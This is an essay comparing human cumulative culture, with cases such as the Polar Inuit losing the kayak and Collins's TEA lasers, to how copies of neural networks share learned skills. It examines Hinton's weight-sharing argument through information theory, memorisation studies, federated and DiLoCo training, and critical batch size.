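# Cumulative Culture and AI: Whether Machines That Share Learned Skills Could Outpace Human Knowledge Accumulation

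## Human knowledge accumulation and what a trained network stores

Cumulative culture is knowledge and skill that build up over generations until they exceed what one person could invent alone. Anthropologists and psychologists use the idea to explain how people with much the same brains came to live in deserts, in rainforests and on sea ice, and later to work out particle physics. People pass on knowledge and skills through speech, writing, demonstration and teaching, but each learner must still practise to master a skill. An AI system built on a neural network stores its skills as a long list of numbers that a computer can copy. This raises the question of whether machines that share skills this way could accumulate knowledge faster than humans do.

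In surgery, for example, experienced surgeons cannot transfer their practice directly to a trainee, who has to start near the beginning. The American Board of Surgery's *General Surgery Training Requirements* set a minimum of five years of residency and 850 operations. To claim an operation as surgeon, a trainee must have personally performed all of it or its critical parts. Surgeons keep improving long after that kind of minimum. Vickers, Bianco and colleagues, in *The surgical learning curve for prostate cancer control after radical prostatectomy*, analysed the records of 7,765 patients whose surgeons had removed the prostate to treat cancer. For a typical patient, the estimated chance of signs of the cancer returning within five years was 17.9% with a surgeon who had done 10 such operations before, and 10.7% with one who had done 250. The estimates adjust for differences between patients,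 but the study is observational, and some of the gap may reflect which surgeons go on to perform 250 operations.

A trained network's skill is stored in a file of numbers. A model with 70 billion numbers at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, and a second computer that receives the file can perform as well as the original as soon as the transfer finishes.

### Cumulative culture and the ratchet

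That contrast concerns one skill passing from one holder to another, whereas accumulation is a longer process. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues introduced the term "cumulative culture" in 1993 to explain why human traditions grow more complex while those of other animals seem not to. In Tomasello's account, somebody invents a crude version of a tool or practice, a later user improves it, and others adopt the improvement, perhaps without change for many generations, until somebody improves it again. This process is usually compared to a ratchet, a device that moves in only one direction, because improvements are kept and built on instead of being lost. In *Ratcheting up the ratchet*, Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2009) contrast this with chimpanzee traditions, which in their view differ from group to group but stay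 within what the species could already do.

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson emphasise the result of cumulative culture, which is behaviour that "no single human individual could invent on their own". The kayak is a good example because one group lost it. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes how this happened to the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older people who knew how to make the group's more complex tools, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found no kayaks, no bows and no fishing spears of the usual Inuit kind, although the local streams were full of char. The Polar Inuit remembered these tools but could not make them. Around 1862 a party of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing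 tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their shrinking population began to grow. Decades later their kayaks still resembled the broad Baffin Island type more than the sleek West Greenland one, which suggests that they had copied the visitors' design rather than reinvented their own.

The evidence comes from travellers' reports about one small population, so it leaves open whether a larger group would have managed the reinvention. This group did not, despite having forty years, an obvious need and a memory of the finished object. Boyd and colleagues also discuss John Franklin's well-equipped British expedition, whose men died of starvation and scurvy (and perhaps lead poisoning) after ice trapped their ships off King William Island in 1846. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island in 1903–1904 and learned from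 the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage sled dogs. His crew survived.

Researchers disagree about how much of human life cumulative culture explains. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, note that some researchers think an individual could reconstruct most human traditions alone, and that some evolutionary psychologists credit complex behaviour to genes and individual reasoning instead. There is more agreement on what cumulative culture requires. Someone has to innovate, others have to select the improvement over the alternatives, and the improvement has to reach the next learners without too much loss. Then the cycle has to repeat. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, in *Machine Culture*, use the Darwinian terms variation, selection and transmission for these three steps.

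The kayak again illustrates this. When firearms spread in West Greenland, hunters found that their kayaks veered off course while they picked up and aimed a gun. According to Boyd and colleagues, a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried to solve this in 1824 by trailing a line behind his kayak, which failed. He then fastened a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a European ship's rudder, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him anyway, perhaps because of his standing. Their versions were so crude that they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, where the plates turned out to steady the boat well enough for shooting. Over the next fifty years, other hunters refined this accidental design into the modern kayak keel.

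Nobody in that story designed the keel, and innovation often needs less insight than one might think. Boyd and colleagues give a geometrical reason. Near any reasonable design that is not yet the best possible, about half of small random changes are improvements, while large ones seldom are. Somebody who inherits a good bow and slightly changes its width therefore has a far easier task than somebody who starts with a stick. Choosing what to copy can take just as little insight. A young archer who sees that his uncle's bow shoots farther may copy its thickness, its taper and the way the sinew is plaited, even though only the plaiting matters. The useless features add noise, but the useful one still spreads. But people also copy useless habits from successful and prestigious people, and harmful practices can spread the same way.

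Researchers are less certain how accurately skills must be passed on. On the standard view, a ratchet needs accurate copying, through imitation or teaching. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites experiments in which simple tools improved down a chain of learners even though each learner saw only the finished product and guessed at the method. Guessing works poorly when the method is hard to infer from the object, as with a kayak, and small or isolated groups are then the most likely to lose a skill altogether, a danger that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich has modelled mathematically. Mesoudi and Thornton report that in some models learning takes more effort as culture accumulates, because each generation has more to learn, and this can slow the ratchet down. This matters when comparing people with machines, because copying a file avoids much of that effort.

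Two animal studies help show what counts as cumulative culture. Meerkat pups learned from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters had introduced. The habit spread but nobody improved on it, so Mesoudi and Thornton do not class it as cumulative. In a study of homing pigeons, experimenters let one bird learn a route home, paired it with a novice, and then repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a new novice. After five such "generations", the birds flew shorter routes than lone birds or fixed pairs that had made the same number of flights. This meets every minimum condition for a ratchet, even though pigeons are not thought to have much foresight. But a route home has a fixed optimum, so improvement stops once the birds fly straight. Human culture keeps creating new problems to solve, as the car did for tyre makers. Some recent work on the definition of cumulative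 culture treats this open-endedness, more than accumulation itself, as distinctively human.

### What a trained network stores

A neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another through many simple steps. A language model first converts text into numbers. Each layer then multiplies its input by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple function. The final output is a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training adjusts the weights, which hold the network's learned abilities. The rest of the program, which sets the number of layers and the connections, is short by comparison. The weights are useful only in the arrangement they were trained in.

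A network starts training with random weights, so its output is nonsense. The training program takes an example, such as a sentence with its next word hidden, runs the network on it and measures the error, which is large if the network gave the true next word a low probability. It then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the error would rise or fall as each weight increases. The program moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, by a small fraction of its value in the gradient, and goes on to the next example.

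A network with one weight illustrates the arithmetic of training. Suppose it multiplies its input by a weight of 2, and the task is to turn 3 into 9. The output is 6, so the squared error is 9. The slope of the squared error with respect to the weight is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so raising the weight lowers the error. With a step size of 0.01, the weight rises by 0.18 to 2.18, the output becomes 6.54, and the squared error falls to about 6.05. More steps bring the weight close to 3, where the error is zero. Training a large model applies the same procedure to billions of weights, using a huge amount of text. Further rounds usually follow, in which the program adjusts the weights to favor answers that people or automatic checks have scored well.

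Engineers cannot simply read a rule or a fact from any line of the resulting file, because each ability is spread across many weights and most weights play a part in many abilities. In this respect a network's skill resembles tacit skill, which people cannot fully put into words and others acquire largely by practice. Being able to describe a kayak did not enable the Polar Inuit to build one, but engineers can copy a network's skill without being able to describe it.

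Inference is the use of a network after training, when the program computes output text from input text without changing the weights. An instance is one running copy of a model. A company may run many thousands of instances of the same model at once, each handling a different person's request with the same weights. An instance can use what a user tells it because the conversation so far is part of its input. That information is lost when the conversation ends unless another program saves the text.

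Most released models keep fixed weights for several practical reasons. Computing a gradient takes about three times as much arithmetic as producing an answer, and much more memory. Ordinary conversations seldom supply a correct answer that could be used to measure the model's error. Networks trained on new material also tend to lose earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Finally, developers test a particular set of weights before release. If those weights changed with every conversation, the test results would soon no longer apply, and one user's private details or deliberate falsehoods could affect the answers other users get. Developers therefore usually gather data, train again and release a new version.

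This makes the comparison with the surgeon less one-sided. A surgeon is slightly better prepared after each difficult operation, but a released model with fixed weights is no more skilled at its millionth task than at its first. Continual learning means learning lastingly from new experience after release without losing earlier abilities. People do this naturally, within limits, but most deployed models do not.

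A machine's weights do not have to stay fixed, however. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (Whiten, Biro and colleagues, 2021) describes swarms of simple robots in which each robot acts according to control parameters, such as the weights of a small neural network. Each robot sends its neighbours its parameters and a score for its performance at a task such as foraging. It adopts the best-rated parameters it receives, with small random changes. This process has all three parts of a ratchet: the random changes provide innovation, the scores drive selection, and the radio link transmits the parameters with almost no loss. As with the pigeons, the goal is fixed, because a person chose the task and wrote the scoring rule.

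### Three senses of "outpace"

Machines might outpace people at spreading a known skill, pooling what many learners have experienced, or discovering things that nobody knew. These are separate achievements that require different evidence.

How easily an existing skill spreads depends on the time and cost of passing it on at full strength. A doctor may need five years of residency to acquire skills, while a computer can receive them in a file transfer. Machines have a clear advantage when the computers run the same network, although this comparison leaves out the cost of training the network in the first place.

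Pooling means combining what several instances learned from different experience into one model. A human group knows more than any of its members, but that knowledge is divided among them. Whiten and colleagues cite a study of the BaYaka, foragers in the Congo, who between them use 32 medicinal plants; no one person in the study knew all of them. No human community has an equivalent of a single model that had learned from the experience of a thousand instances. Copying a model is not enough to produce this, because a thousand instances with fixed weights may each do different work all day without any of it changing the weights.

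Brinkmann and colleagues cite the board game Go as a case of a machine adding new knowledge. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five, playing one move that it had estimated a human would choose with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It learned by playing against itself, rediscovered known human strategies and went beyond them. The quality of professional players' decisions, which had barely changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose quickly, partly through moves that resembled neither earlier human play nor the program's. This was new knowledge by any reasonable standard, and people built on it. But Go has complete rules and every game ends in an unambiguous result, so selecting the better strategies takes almost no effort, whereas a new drug or legal rule can't be judged automatically in this way.

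An advantage in one of these senses need not carry over to the others. Boyd and colleagues describe evolutionary models in which the only benefit of copying is that it takes less effort than learning for oneself. Copiers multiply and increasingly copy from one another, so as the environment changes, a growing share of what they copy is out of date. They stop spreading when they do no better than those who learn for themselves, and by then the population is no better adapted than one without any copying. Copying raises the average only if it also helps the population produce useful new information, for instance by letting learners start from an improved design. The models assume that natural selection sets the balance between copying and learning. Software does not spread that way, so the exact result does not transfer, but the reasoning is still relevant because a copy contains no information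 that the original lacked. A million copies of one model are in the same position as the meerkats with their eggs until something improves the weights.

Pooling can itself lead to new knowledge when it brings together ideas that had been apart, as when a bowyer combines the best bow in one community with the best sinew plaiting in the next. Mesoudi and Thornton cite an analysis of patents which found that the share of inventions combining two or more earlier patents has grown since 1870. How much new knowledge arises this way inside a pooled network is an empirical question.

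Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued publicly that AI systems can share what they learn so much more efficiently than people that their knowledge could come to accumulate faster than ours. The full claim covers spreading, pooling and adding new knowledge, while a weaker version covers only the first two.

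## How much passes through speech, practice and shared weights

Hinton's argument in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* starts from a trade-off in computer design. Digital machines use a lot of energy and need precise manufacturing, but exactly the same model can run on physically different machines. Hinton calls the model "immortal" because it survives the loss of any of them. Low-power analogue circuits could instead learn to exploit the quirks of one particular piece of hardware, as he thinks biology does, but whatever they learned would be useless elsewhere and would disappear when that hardware failed. Hinton calls this mortal computation, and he discussed it in December 2022 in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, a paper on how such hardware might learn.

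A mortal learner can pass on its knowledge only by getting a younger one to imitate its outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". Identical digital copies can share what they learn faster. Each copy processes different data and computes how its own weights should change. The copies then average these changes and all apply the result, so each one benefits from data that only the others processed. Because the copies stay identical, they can repeat the process.

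In an interview with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell in *Machine Learning*, Hinton estimates that a sentence conveys perhaps 100 bits and that a speaker manages about ten bits a second at best. Copies of a model with a trillion weights, he says, share on the order of a trillion bits each time they exchange weight changes. He concludes that they are "billions of times better than us at sharing", which is consistent with his figures, since a trillion is ten billion times a hundred. He gave the same trillion-bit figure on a 2026 podcast quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*.

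Hinton told Mitchell that this argument persuaded him in early 2023 that AI was an existential threat. He has returned to it since. He took the question as the title of his 2024 *Romanes Lecture* at the University of Oxford, and he called digital intelligence "far superior" in a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post. He also argues from the number of connections. In a television exchange reproduced by Digital Scholarship, he says the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections and a human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbot knows far more. He takes this as a sign that the chatbot has a better way of getting knowledge into its connections.

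Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston use Hinton's distinction but disagree with him about what intelligence requires. In *Mortal Computation* (2023), they accept that a mortal system's knowledge is lost with its hardware, yet argue that artificial general intelligence may need mortal computation anyway, and they emphasise its advantages at a time of climate change. They do not claim that mortal systems share knowledge well, so Hinton's comparison of the two channels has to be tested separately.

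### Speech, behaviour and memory in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, an outcome the receiver expected with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. A fair coin toss carries one bit, a draw from eight equally likely cards carries three, and news the receiver was already certain of carries none. The same message can therefore carry more bits to one receiver than to another.

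In a 2019 paper, the linguist Christophe Coupé and his colleagues compared how fast speakers of 17 languages convey information, using recordings of native speakers reading the same short texts aloud. They estimated how much information a syllable carries once the listener knows the syllable before it, and multiplied this by the number of syllables spoken per second. Japanese speakers produce more syllables per second than Vietnamese speakers, but each syllable carries less information. Despite such differences, the languages cluster around 39 bits a second.

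That figure is somewhat high, because a listener who follows the topic can predict much more than the previous syllable alone would allow. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that printed English carries about one bit per letter for a reader who knows the preceding text. A 20-word sentence has about 100 letters, so it carries about 100 bits, which matches Hinton's figure. Saying it at 150 words a minute takes eight seconds, or about 12 bits a second, so Hinton's figures for human speech are reasonable.

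The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister found similar rates for behaviour in general in their 2024 review *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. A skilled typist makes about ten keystrokes a second, each worth roughly one bit because English is so predictable. To solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, a competitor must first memorise which of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements it is in, or about 65 bits. The best competitors do this in about five and a half seconds, a rate of 12 bits a second. Zheng and Meister contrast such rates with the billion or so bits a second that the sense organs collect. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in 2025 that 10 bits a second describes deliberate choices and leaves out the unconscious control of movement and posture. Their objection matters for manual skills, which consist largely of such control.

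Memory seems to fill up even more slowly. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used tests of memory for text and pictures to estimate that people retain one or two bits per second of study. Allowing for forgetting, he arrived at about a billion bits over a lifetime, or 125 megabytes. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate of what people can recall or recognise in a test, and it does not cover skills such as walking or tying a suture.

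### What words leave out

Even a complete description of a skill, however fast it is transmitted, may not be enough to perform it. In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up this tacit knowledge as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers toward that side, and the curvature needed for a given angle of lean is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and memorising it won't stop a beginner from falling off.

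The sociologist Harry Collins found the same difficulty among physicists. In the early 1970s he studied laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The design was in print and the builders were experts, but Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and some who had such contact still failed. One electrical lead had to be short, for example, but some early builders who had made it short enough did not know that this was why their lasers worked. Even a physicist who had built one working laser had trouble with his second.

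Collins studied only a few laboratories and a then-new device, and a commercial manual can eventually explain much of what the first builders could not. His cases still help explain why instructions fall short. Experts may omit details because they don't realize those details matter. Some instructions, such as how hard to pull a thread without cutting the tissue, refer to sensations and mean little to a learner who has never felt them.

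Learners acquire the rest of a skill through practice, by trying something, sensing the result and adjusting. Most of the information in this process comes from the learner's own hands and eyes, and the teacher's words mainly direct attention to the parts that matter. The number of bits in a surgeon's advice is therefore smaller than the amount a trainee learns after hearing it, but larger than the amount of the skill that the words contain. Practice also fits the skill to one particular body and brain, which makes it an example of what Hinton calls mortal computation. Even a complete list of the connections in an expert's brain would not help a trainee, whose neurons are wired differently.

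A digital copy avoids both difficulties, because the file contains every weight and the receiving computer runs the same network. But we cannot tell from this how much new information the file contains.

### How much a weight update can carry

Suppose two computers hold the same model with a trillion weights. The first trains on a million tokens of new experience and sends the second the resulting change in every weight. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. At 16 bits per weight, the message is 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes.

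That message depends only on the starting weights, the training program, the new tokens and any random choices during training, such as the order of the examples. The receiving computer already has the starting weights and the program, so the sender could transmit just the tokens and the random choices, and the receiver could run the training itself to produce the same changes. Sending the longer message would therefore give the receiver no additional information.

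In symbols, let W be the starting weights, D the new experience, R the random choices and W′ the weights after training. Since W′ is a function of W, D and R,

H(W′ | W) ≤ H(D | W) + H(R),

where H(D | W) is the average number of bits needed to describe the experience to somebody who already has the model. A program usually generates R from a single starting number a few dozen bits long, so R adds almost nothing.

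The model helps keep H(D | W) small, because a token that it gave a high probability takes few bits to transmit. At an average of one or two bits per token, which is plausible for familiar kinds of material, a million tokens take one to two million bits, or at most 250 kilobytes. The list of weight changes is 8 to 16 million times as long. Even without any compression, when picking out one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, the list would still be more than 900,000 times as long as the experience that produced it.

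In practice, the second computer might not reproduce the changes exactly. The South Korean news site OhmyNews points out in *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?") that parallel calculations can give slightly different results on different hardware. Recording those differences would take extra bits, but the receiver would learn nothing from them because they are rounding noise.

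Engineers already exploit this redundancy. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (Havasi, Peharz and Hernández Lobato) describes a way to transmit trained weights in much less space than they normally occupy. The sender and receiver use a shared random-number generator to produce the same long list of candidate weights, and the sender transmits only the position of a candidate that works well. The length of this message depends on how much the training data narrowed down the choice, not directly on the number of weights.

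A thousand copies that each process a different million tokens could contribute up to one or two billion bits to a shared update. To reach Hinton's trillion bits, the copies would together need to process half a trillion to a trillion tokens between exchanges. That is comparable to a large part of a model's original training and far more than a single training step normally uses.

### How much the weights hold

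Training usually falls short of the limit just described. In 2024 the computer scientists Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much language models can store by training them on made-up biographies, whose information content they could calculate exactly. The models could store about two bits per weight, but only after training on each fact about 1,000 times. After 100 times, they stored about one bit per weight. A model that trains on its new experience only once will therefore retain only part of it.

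John Morris and his colleagues used a different method in their 2025 paper *How much do language models memorize?* They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. They kept adding strings until the models could hold no more. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight, and doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised this only slightly. The two methods agree to within a factor of two, but both studies used models much smaller than a trillion weights and data unlike ordinary text, so applying their results to the largest models is an extrapolation.

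At these densities, a model with a trillion weights would hold between 2 and 3.6 trillion bits. Hinton's figure of a trillion bits is therefore a low estimate of how much a computer that starts with nothing could receive from a copy of the whole trained model. It is far too high for an update between copies that already share almost everything.

| What the sender transmits | Length of the message | Approximate limit on new information for the receiver |
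|---|---|---|
| A spoken sentence of 20 words | about 100 bits | about 100 bits |
| Weight changes from a million tokens | 16 trillion bits | 1 to 2 million bits |
| Averaged changes from 1,000 copies, a million tokens each | 16 trillion bits | 1 to 2 billion bits |
| A whole trained model, sent to an empty machine | 16 trillion bits | 2 to 3.6 trillion bits |

These measurements support Hinton's view that networks store learned facts in their connections much more densely than people do. Landauer's billion bits, spread over 100 trillion connections, come to one hundred-thousandth of a bit per connection, compared with two bits or more per weight in a network. A trillion-weight model could hold 2,000 to 3,600 times as much as Landauer's estimate for a person, which fits Hinton's statement that chatbots can learn "thousands of times more than any one person". That match is partly luck, since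 Landauer left out skills, which may occupy much of the brain.

### How little a reward conveys

Text carries much more information than the feedback that trains many newer abilities. In reinforcement learning, a checker scores the model's attempts, and training favours those that score well. A pass-or-fail score conveys at most one bit per attempt, and only when the model passes half the time. When one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the average falls to 0.08 bits, because the model learns little from yet another failure.

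John Schulman and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines calculated in their 2025 article *LoRA Without Regret* that training on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, gives 320,000 scores, and so at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. They suspected that such training would need few adjustable weights, so they froze the original model and trained a small set of added weights, about three million for a model with eight billion. The model learned as well as it did when they adjusted all of its weights.

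This result supports the limit on updates, but it also weakens any argument that judges learning by bits alone, because the value of a message depends heavily on what the receiver can already do with it. Those few kilobytes of scores produced a large improvement in mathematics, probably because the model already had most of the necessary abilities and the scores indicated which to use. Similarly, advice to shorten one lead would have helped a physicist struggling with a TEA laser, and it takes far fewer than 100 bits.

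### What the receiver no longer has to do

If the new information fits into 250 kilobytes, the computer could send it as text instead of sending two terabytes of weight changes. Over a fast link of 100 billion bits a second, the weight changes take 160 seconds and the text takes a tiny fraction of a second.

The difference is how much work the receiver has to do. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, so a million tokens require about six million operations per weight. At 400 trillion operations a second, one chip would need just over four hours to do this for the whole model. (The model would not fit on one chip, but the total work is the same.) Applying finished changes takes about one addition per weight, so a thousand computers that receive them avoid about 4,000 chip-hours of training in total.

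People cannot share weights, and a record does not spare them the work of practice. A trainee surgeon with a complete film of a master's career would still have to operate. For machines, a written record spares the receiver the work of gathering the experience, and a weight change also spares it the work of learning from that experience. Skipping that learning requires sending a great deal of data between computers. Hinton's figure of a trillion bits measures the amount of data sent and is a poor guide to how much the copies have learned.

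A good reply from Hinton's side is that information theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed to work something out. By the reasoning above, AlphaGo Zero's weights contain almost no information, because anybody with the rules of Go, the training program and the right random numbers could recreate them. In practice this would take an enormous number of games, so a Go player who receives the finished weights gains a great deal. Most valuable knowledge is somewhat like this, including mathematical proofs, which follow from their axioms but are still useful to receive.

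Hinton can also point out that we should measure what many copies learn together, rather than what one machine learns. He told Mitchell that sharing will matter even more for agents that act in the real world, because they cannot speed up their experience. A computer can process stored images far faster than a person can, but a robot has to wait for glue to dry, and an agent negotiating by email has to wait for replies. A thousand copies can still gather a thousand days of experience in one day. If each copy processes a million tokens that day, together they process about 750 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need 17 years to read that much, and would still need to practise the skills described.

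This reply still leaves the copies with a large advantage, though not the one Hinton calculated. Somebody who listens to speech for eight hours at 39 bits a second hears about 1.1 million bits, roughly the same as the new information in one copy's million tokens. A thousand copies that pool their updates therefore have access to about a thousand times as much, and up to three times more than that using the lower estimates for speech. On these assumptions, the advantage grows with the number of copies and the variety of what they encounter. Adding weights makes the updates larger but adds no new information to them.

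Even this smaller figure holds only if the copies train on what they encounter, which released models generally do not do while in use, as OhmyNews rightly says. Averaging a thousand sets of changes must also preserve most of what each set contained.

Slow human teaching may have one advantage. The blog essay *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?* argues that people understand what they learn differently because each must rebuild it from their own experience, and that these differences are a source of creativity. The essay offers little evidence for this beyond a 2023 study in which children were better at discovering new causal relationships than language models that are now long out of date. Still, cumulative culture needs variation as well as accurate transmission. The younger hunters of West Greenland copied Reimer's rudder badly, and their mistakes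 led to the keel. Copies of a model that average their weights after every exchange have no such mistakes to build on, so any variety has to come from their data or from deliberate randomness.

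## Copying a model and training many copies together

Engineers often round a model's weights to one byte each before using it. A model with a trillion such weights takes up a terabyte, or eight trillion bits, which a link carrying 100 billion bits a second can deliver in 80 seconds. Every machine that has the file can pass it on, so the number of copies can double every 80 seconds, growing from one to 1,024 in a little over 13 minutes. Running a copy costs far more than sending it, because each one needs about a terabyte of fast memory, which takes several specialised chips.

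All copies of a model start with the same skills and faults, so a thousand copies can hold more knowledge than one only if they learn from different data and a program combines the results.

### Averaging gradients at every step

Most large networks already learn this way during their original training. Engineers call the method data parallelism, and *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the most common way to train deep networks on many machines. At each step, as Hinton describes, every machine computes the gradient for its own share of a batch of examples, and then all of them use the average to update their identical weights.

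The network with one weight multiplied its input by 2, when the right weight was 3. Suppose one copy has to turn 3 into 9, for which the slope of the squared error is −18, and another has to turn 1 into 3, for which the slope is 2 × (2 − 3) × 1 = −2. The average slope is −10, so with a step size of 0.01 both copies raise their weight from 2 to 2.10. Engineers usually take larger steps when they average over more examples, and doubling the step size brings the weight to 2.20. A single copy that worked through the two examples one after the other, at the original step size, would reach 2.196, so the two copies make almost the same progress in half as many steps.

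The average of the copies' gradients is the gradient of their average error, so averaging gives every copy the same weights that one machine would have computed from the whole batch, apart from rounding.

But this exactness requires a lot of communication. The machines usually add up their gradients in pieces and then pass the finished pieces round. Each stage moves almost the whole list of gradients through every machine. With a trillion weights at two bytes each, every machine would have to send about four terabytes at each step, which would take more than five minutes over the link described above. Data centres therefore divide a large model among many chips, connect them with much faster links and keep them close together.

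### Exchanging weights less often

Federated averaging reduces the traffic by letting each copy train alone for a while. Brendan McMahan and his colleagues at Google described it in 2017 as a way to train one model on data held on many phones. In each round, a server sends the current weights to a selection of phones. Each phone trains on its own data for several steps, and the server averages the returned weights, giving more influence to phones with more data. *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the main aims as less data transfer and more privacy, since the phones send only their updates.

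*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), short for "distributed low-communication" training, adapted this method to language models. It suits machines grouped in clusters, with fast links within each cluster and slow links between clusters, as *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) explains. Each cluster trains its own copy of the model, usually for many steps. The program then averages the changes in the copies' weights and treats the result as a gradient. It also adds some of the change from earlier rounds, which gives a much better model than plain averaging. With eight copies, DiLoCo performed as well as training that synchronised at every step, while communicating 500 times less.

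That saving is to be expected, because a weight change carries little new information for its length. A list of changes is equally long after one step or 500, so a copy that waits 500 steps before sharing can convey what it learned from 500 times as much data in a message of the same length. But if the copies wait too long, they drift too far apart to average well.

The original DiLoCo sent all the weights in one burst. In 2025, Streaming DiLoCo instead divided them into fragments and sent these at different times while training continued. The copies still had to keep pace with one another, so one broken machine could hold up all the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) lets each copy train at its own speed. A central program merges fragments from whichever copies are ready, giving more weight to copies that have processed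 more data. When a copy that broke down returns, it receives the updates it missed.

The main test trained a model with five billion weights on a trillion tokens of data. Without failures, the version with eight separate copies averaged 69.8 on seven text benchmarks and 58.8 on seven vision benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary data-parallel training. It needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The researchers then simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so that some chip failed about every 26 seconds. The separate copies spent 88% of the available time on useful work, compared with 58% for a data-parallel system that could continue with fewer chips after a failure, and text scores hardly changed.

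The loss in quality is therefore small, and perhaps no more than noise. A different type of model scored 67.9 on text when trained as separate copies and 68.4 with the standard method, but the separate copies also scored 68.4 in a run with simulated failures. Quality fell much further when too few copies were merged at a time. When the copies ran at different speeds and the central program often merged just one, the average vision score dropped from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for more copies brought it back to 37.0. These results come from models with up to nine billion weights and mostly eight copies, so they don't show whether thousands of copies could train separately and still combine as well.

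### Why 10,000 copies do not learn 10,000 times as fast

In the one-weight example, ten copies (five with each example) and a step size ten times as large would reach the right weight of 3 in a single step. More copies could not get there any faster, and a hundred copies with a step size a hundred times as large would overshoot to 12. Real networks need many steps because a gradient gives the slope only at the current weights. Extra copies can make the estimate of that slope more accurate, but they cannot compute the next slope until every copy has updated its weights.

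McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much the extra accuracy is worth. For a single weight, let G be the true slope over all possible data, H the curvature (how quickly the slope changes as the weight moves) and σ² the variance of the slope from one example to another. Averaging over B examples reduces that variance to σ²/B. If the program moves the weight by ε times the measured slope, the expected fall in the error is

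εG² − ½ε²H(G² + σ²/B).

The step size that makes this as large as possible gives a fall of

(G²/2H) ÷ (1 + σ²/(G²B)).

When B is small, doubling it nearly doubles the progress per step. Once B is much larger than σ²/G², the measured slope is already close to the true one, so more examples barely help. McCandlish and colleagues call the equivalent ratio for a whole network the noise scale, and predicted that it would roughly match the largest batch worth using.

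For a complete training run, their analysis leads to two simple relations:

steps = minimum steps × (1 + B_crit/B)

data = minimum data × (1 + B/B_crit)

Here B is the amount of data per step, and B_crit, the critical batch size, is the minimum data divided by the minimum number of steps.

| Data per step | Steps needed, as a multiple of the minimum | Data needed, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
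| one tenth of B_crit | 11 | 1.1 |
| B_crit | 2 | 2 |
| 10 × B_crit | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 × B_crit | 1.01 | 101 |

Suppose that one copy can process a hundredth of B_crit in each step. Alone, it needs 101 times the minimum number of steps. A hundred copies need twice the minimum, so they learn about 50 times as fast. Ten thousand copies need 1.01 times the minimum, so they learn 100 times as fast as one copy, which is nearly the limit but only about twice as fast as a hundred copies. They also use about 100 times as much data as the single copy to reach the same level.

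McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical batch size ranged from 20 images for a network that learned to compress pictures of house numbers to at least 10 million observations for the video game Dota 2. They expected it to be larger for harder tasks, because examples that have less in common give more varied gradients. It also rose during training, typically by a factor of ten or more. Training many copies together is therefore most useful when the experience is varied and the learner has already mastered the basics.

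Later work has revised the numbers and found some limits to the theory. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training language models with one billion and seven billion weights from various checkpoints, using several batch sizes to find the largest that did no harm. This critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. The two values are not interchangeable with those from 2018, when the critical batch size was defined as one that doubles the data needed. By starting with small batches and enlarging them as the limit rose, Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller model in 43% fewer steps, with a slightly better result.

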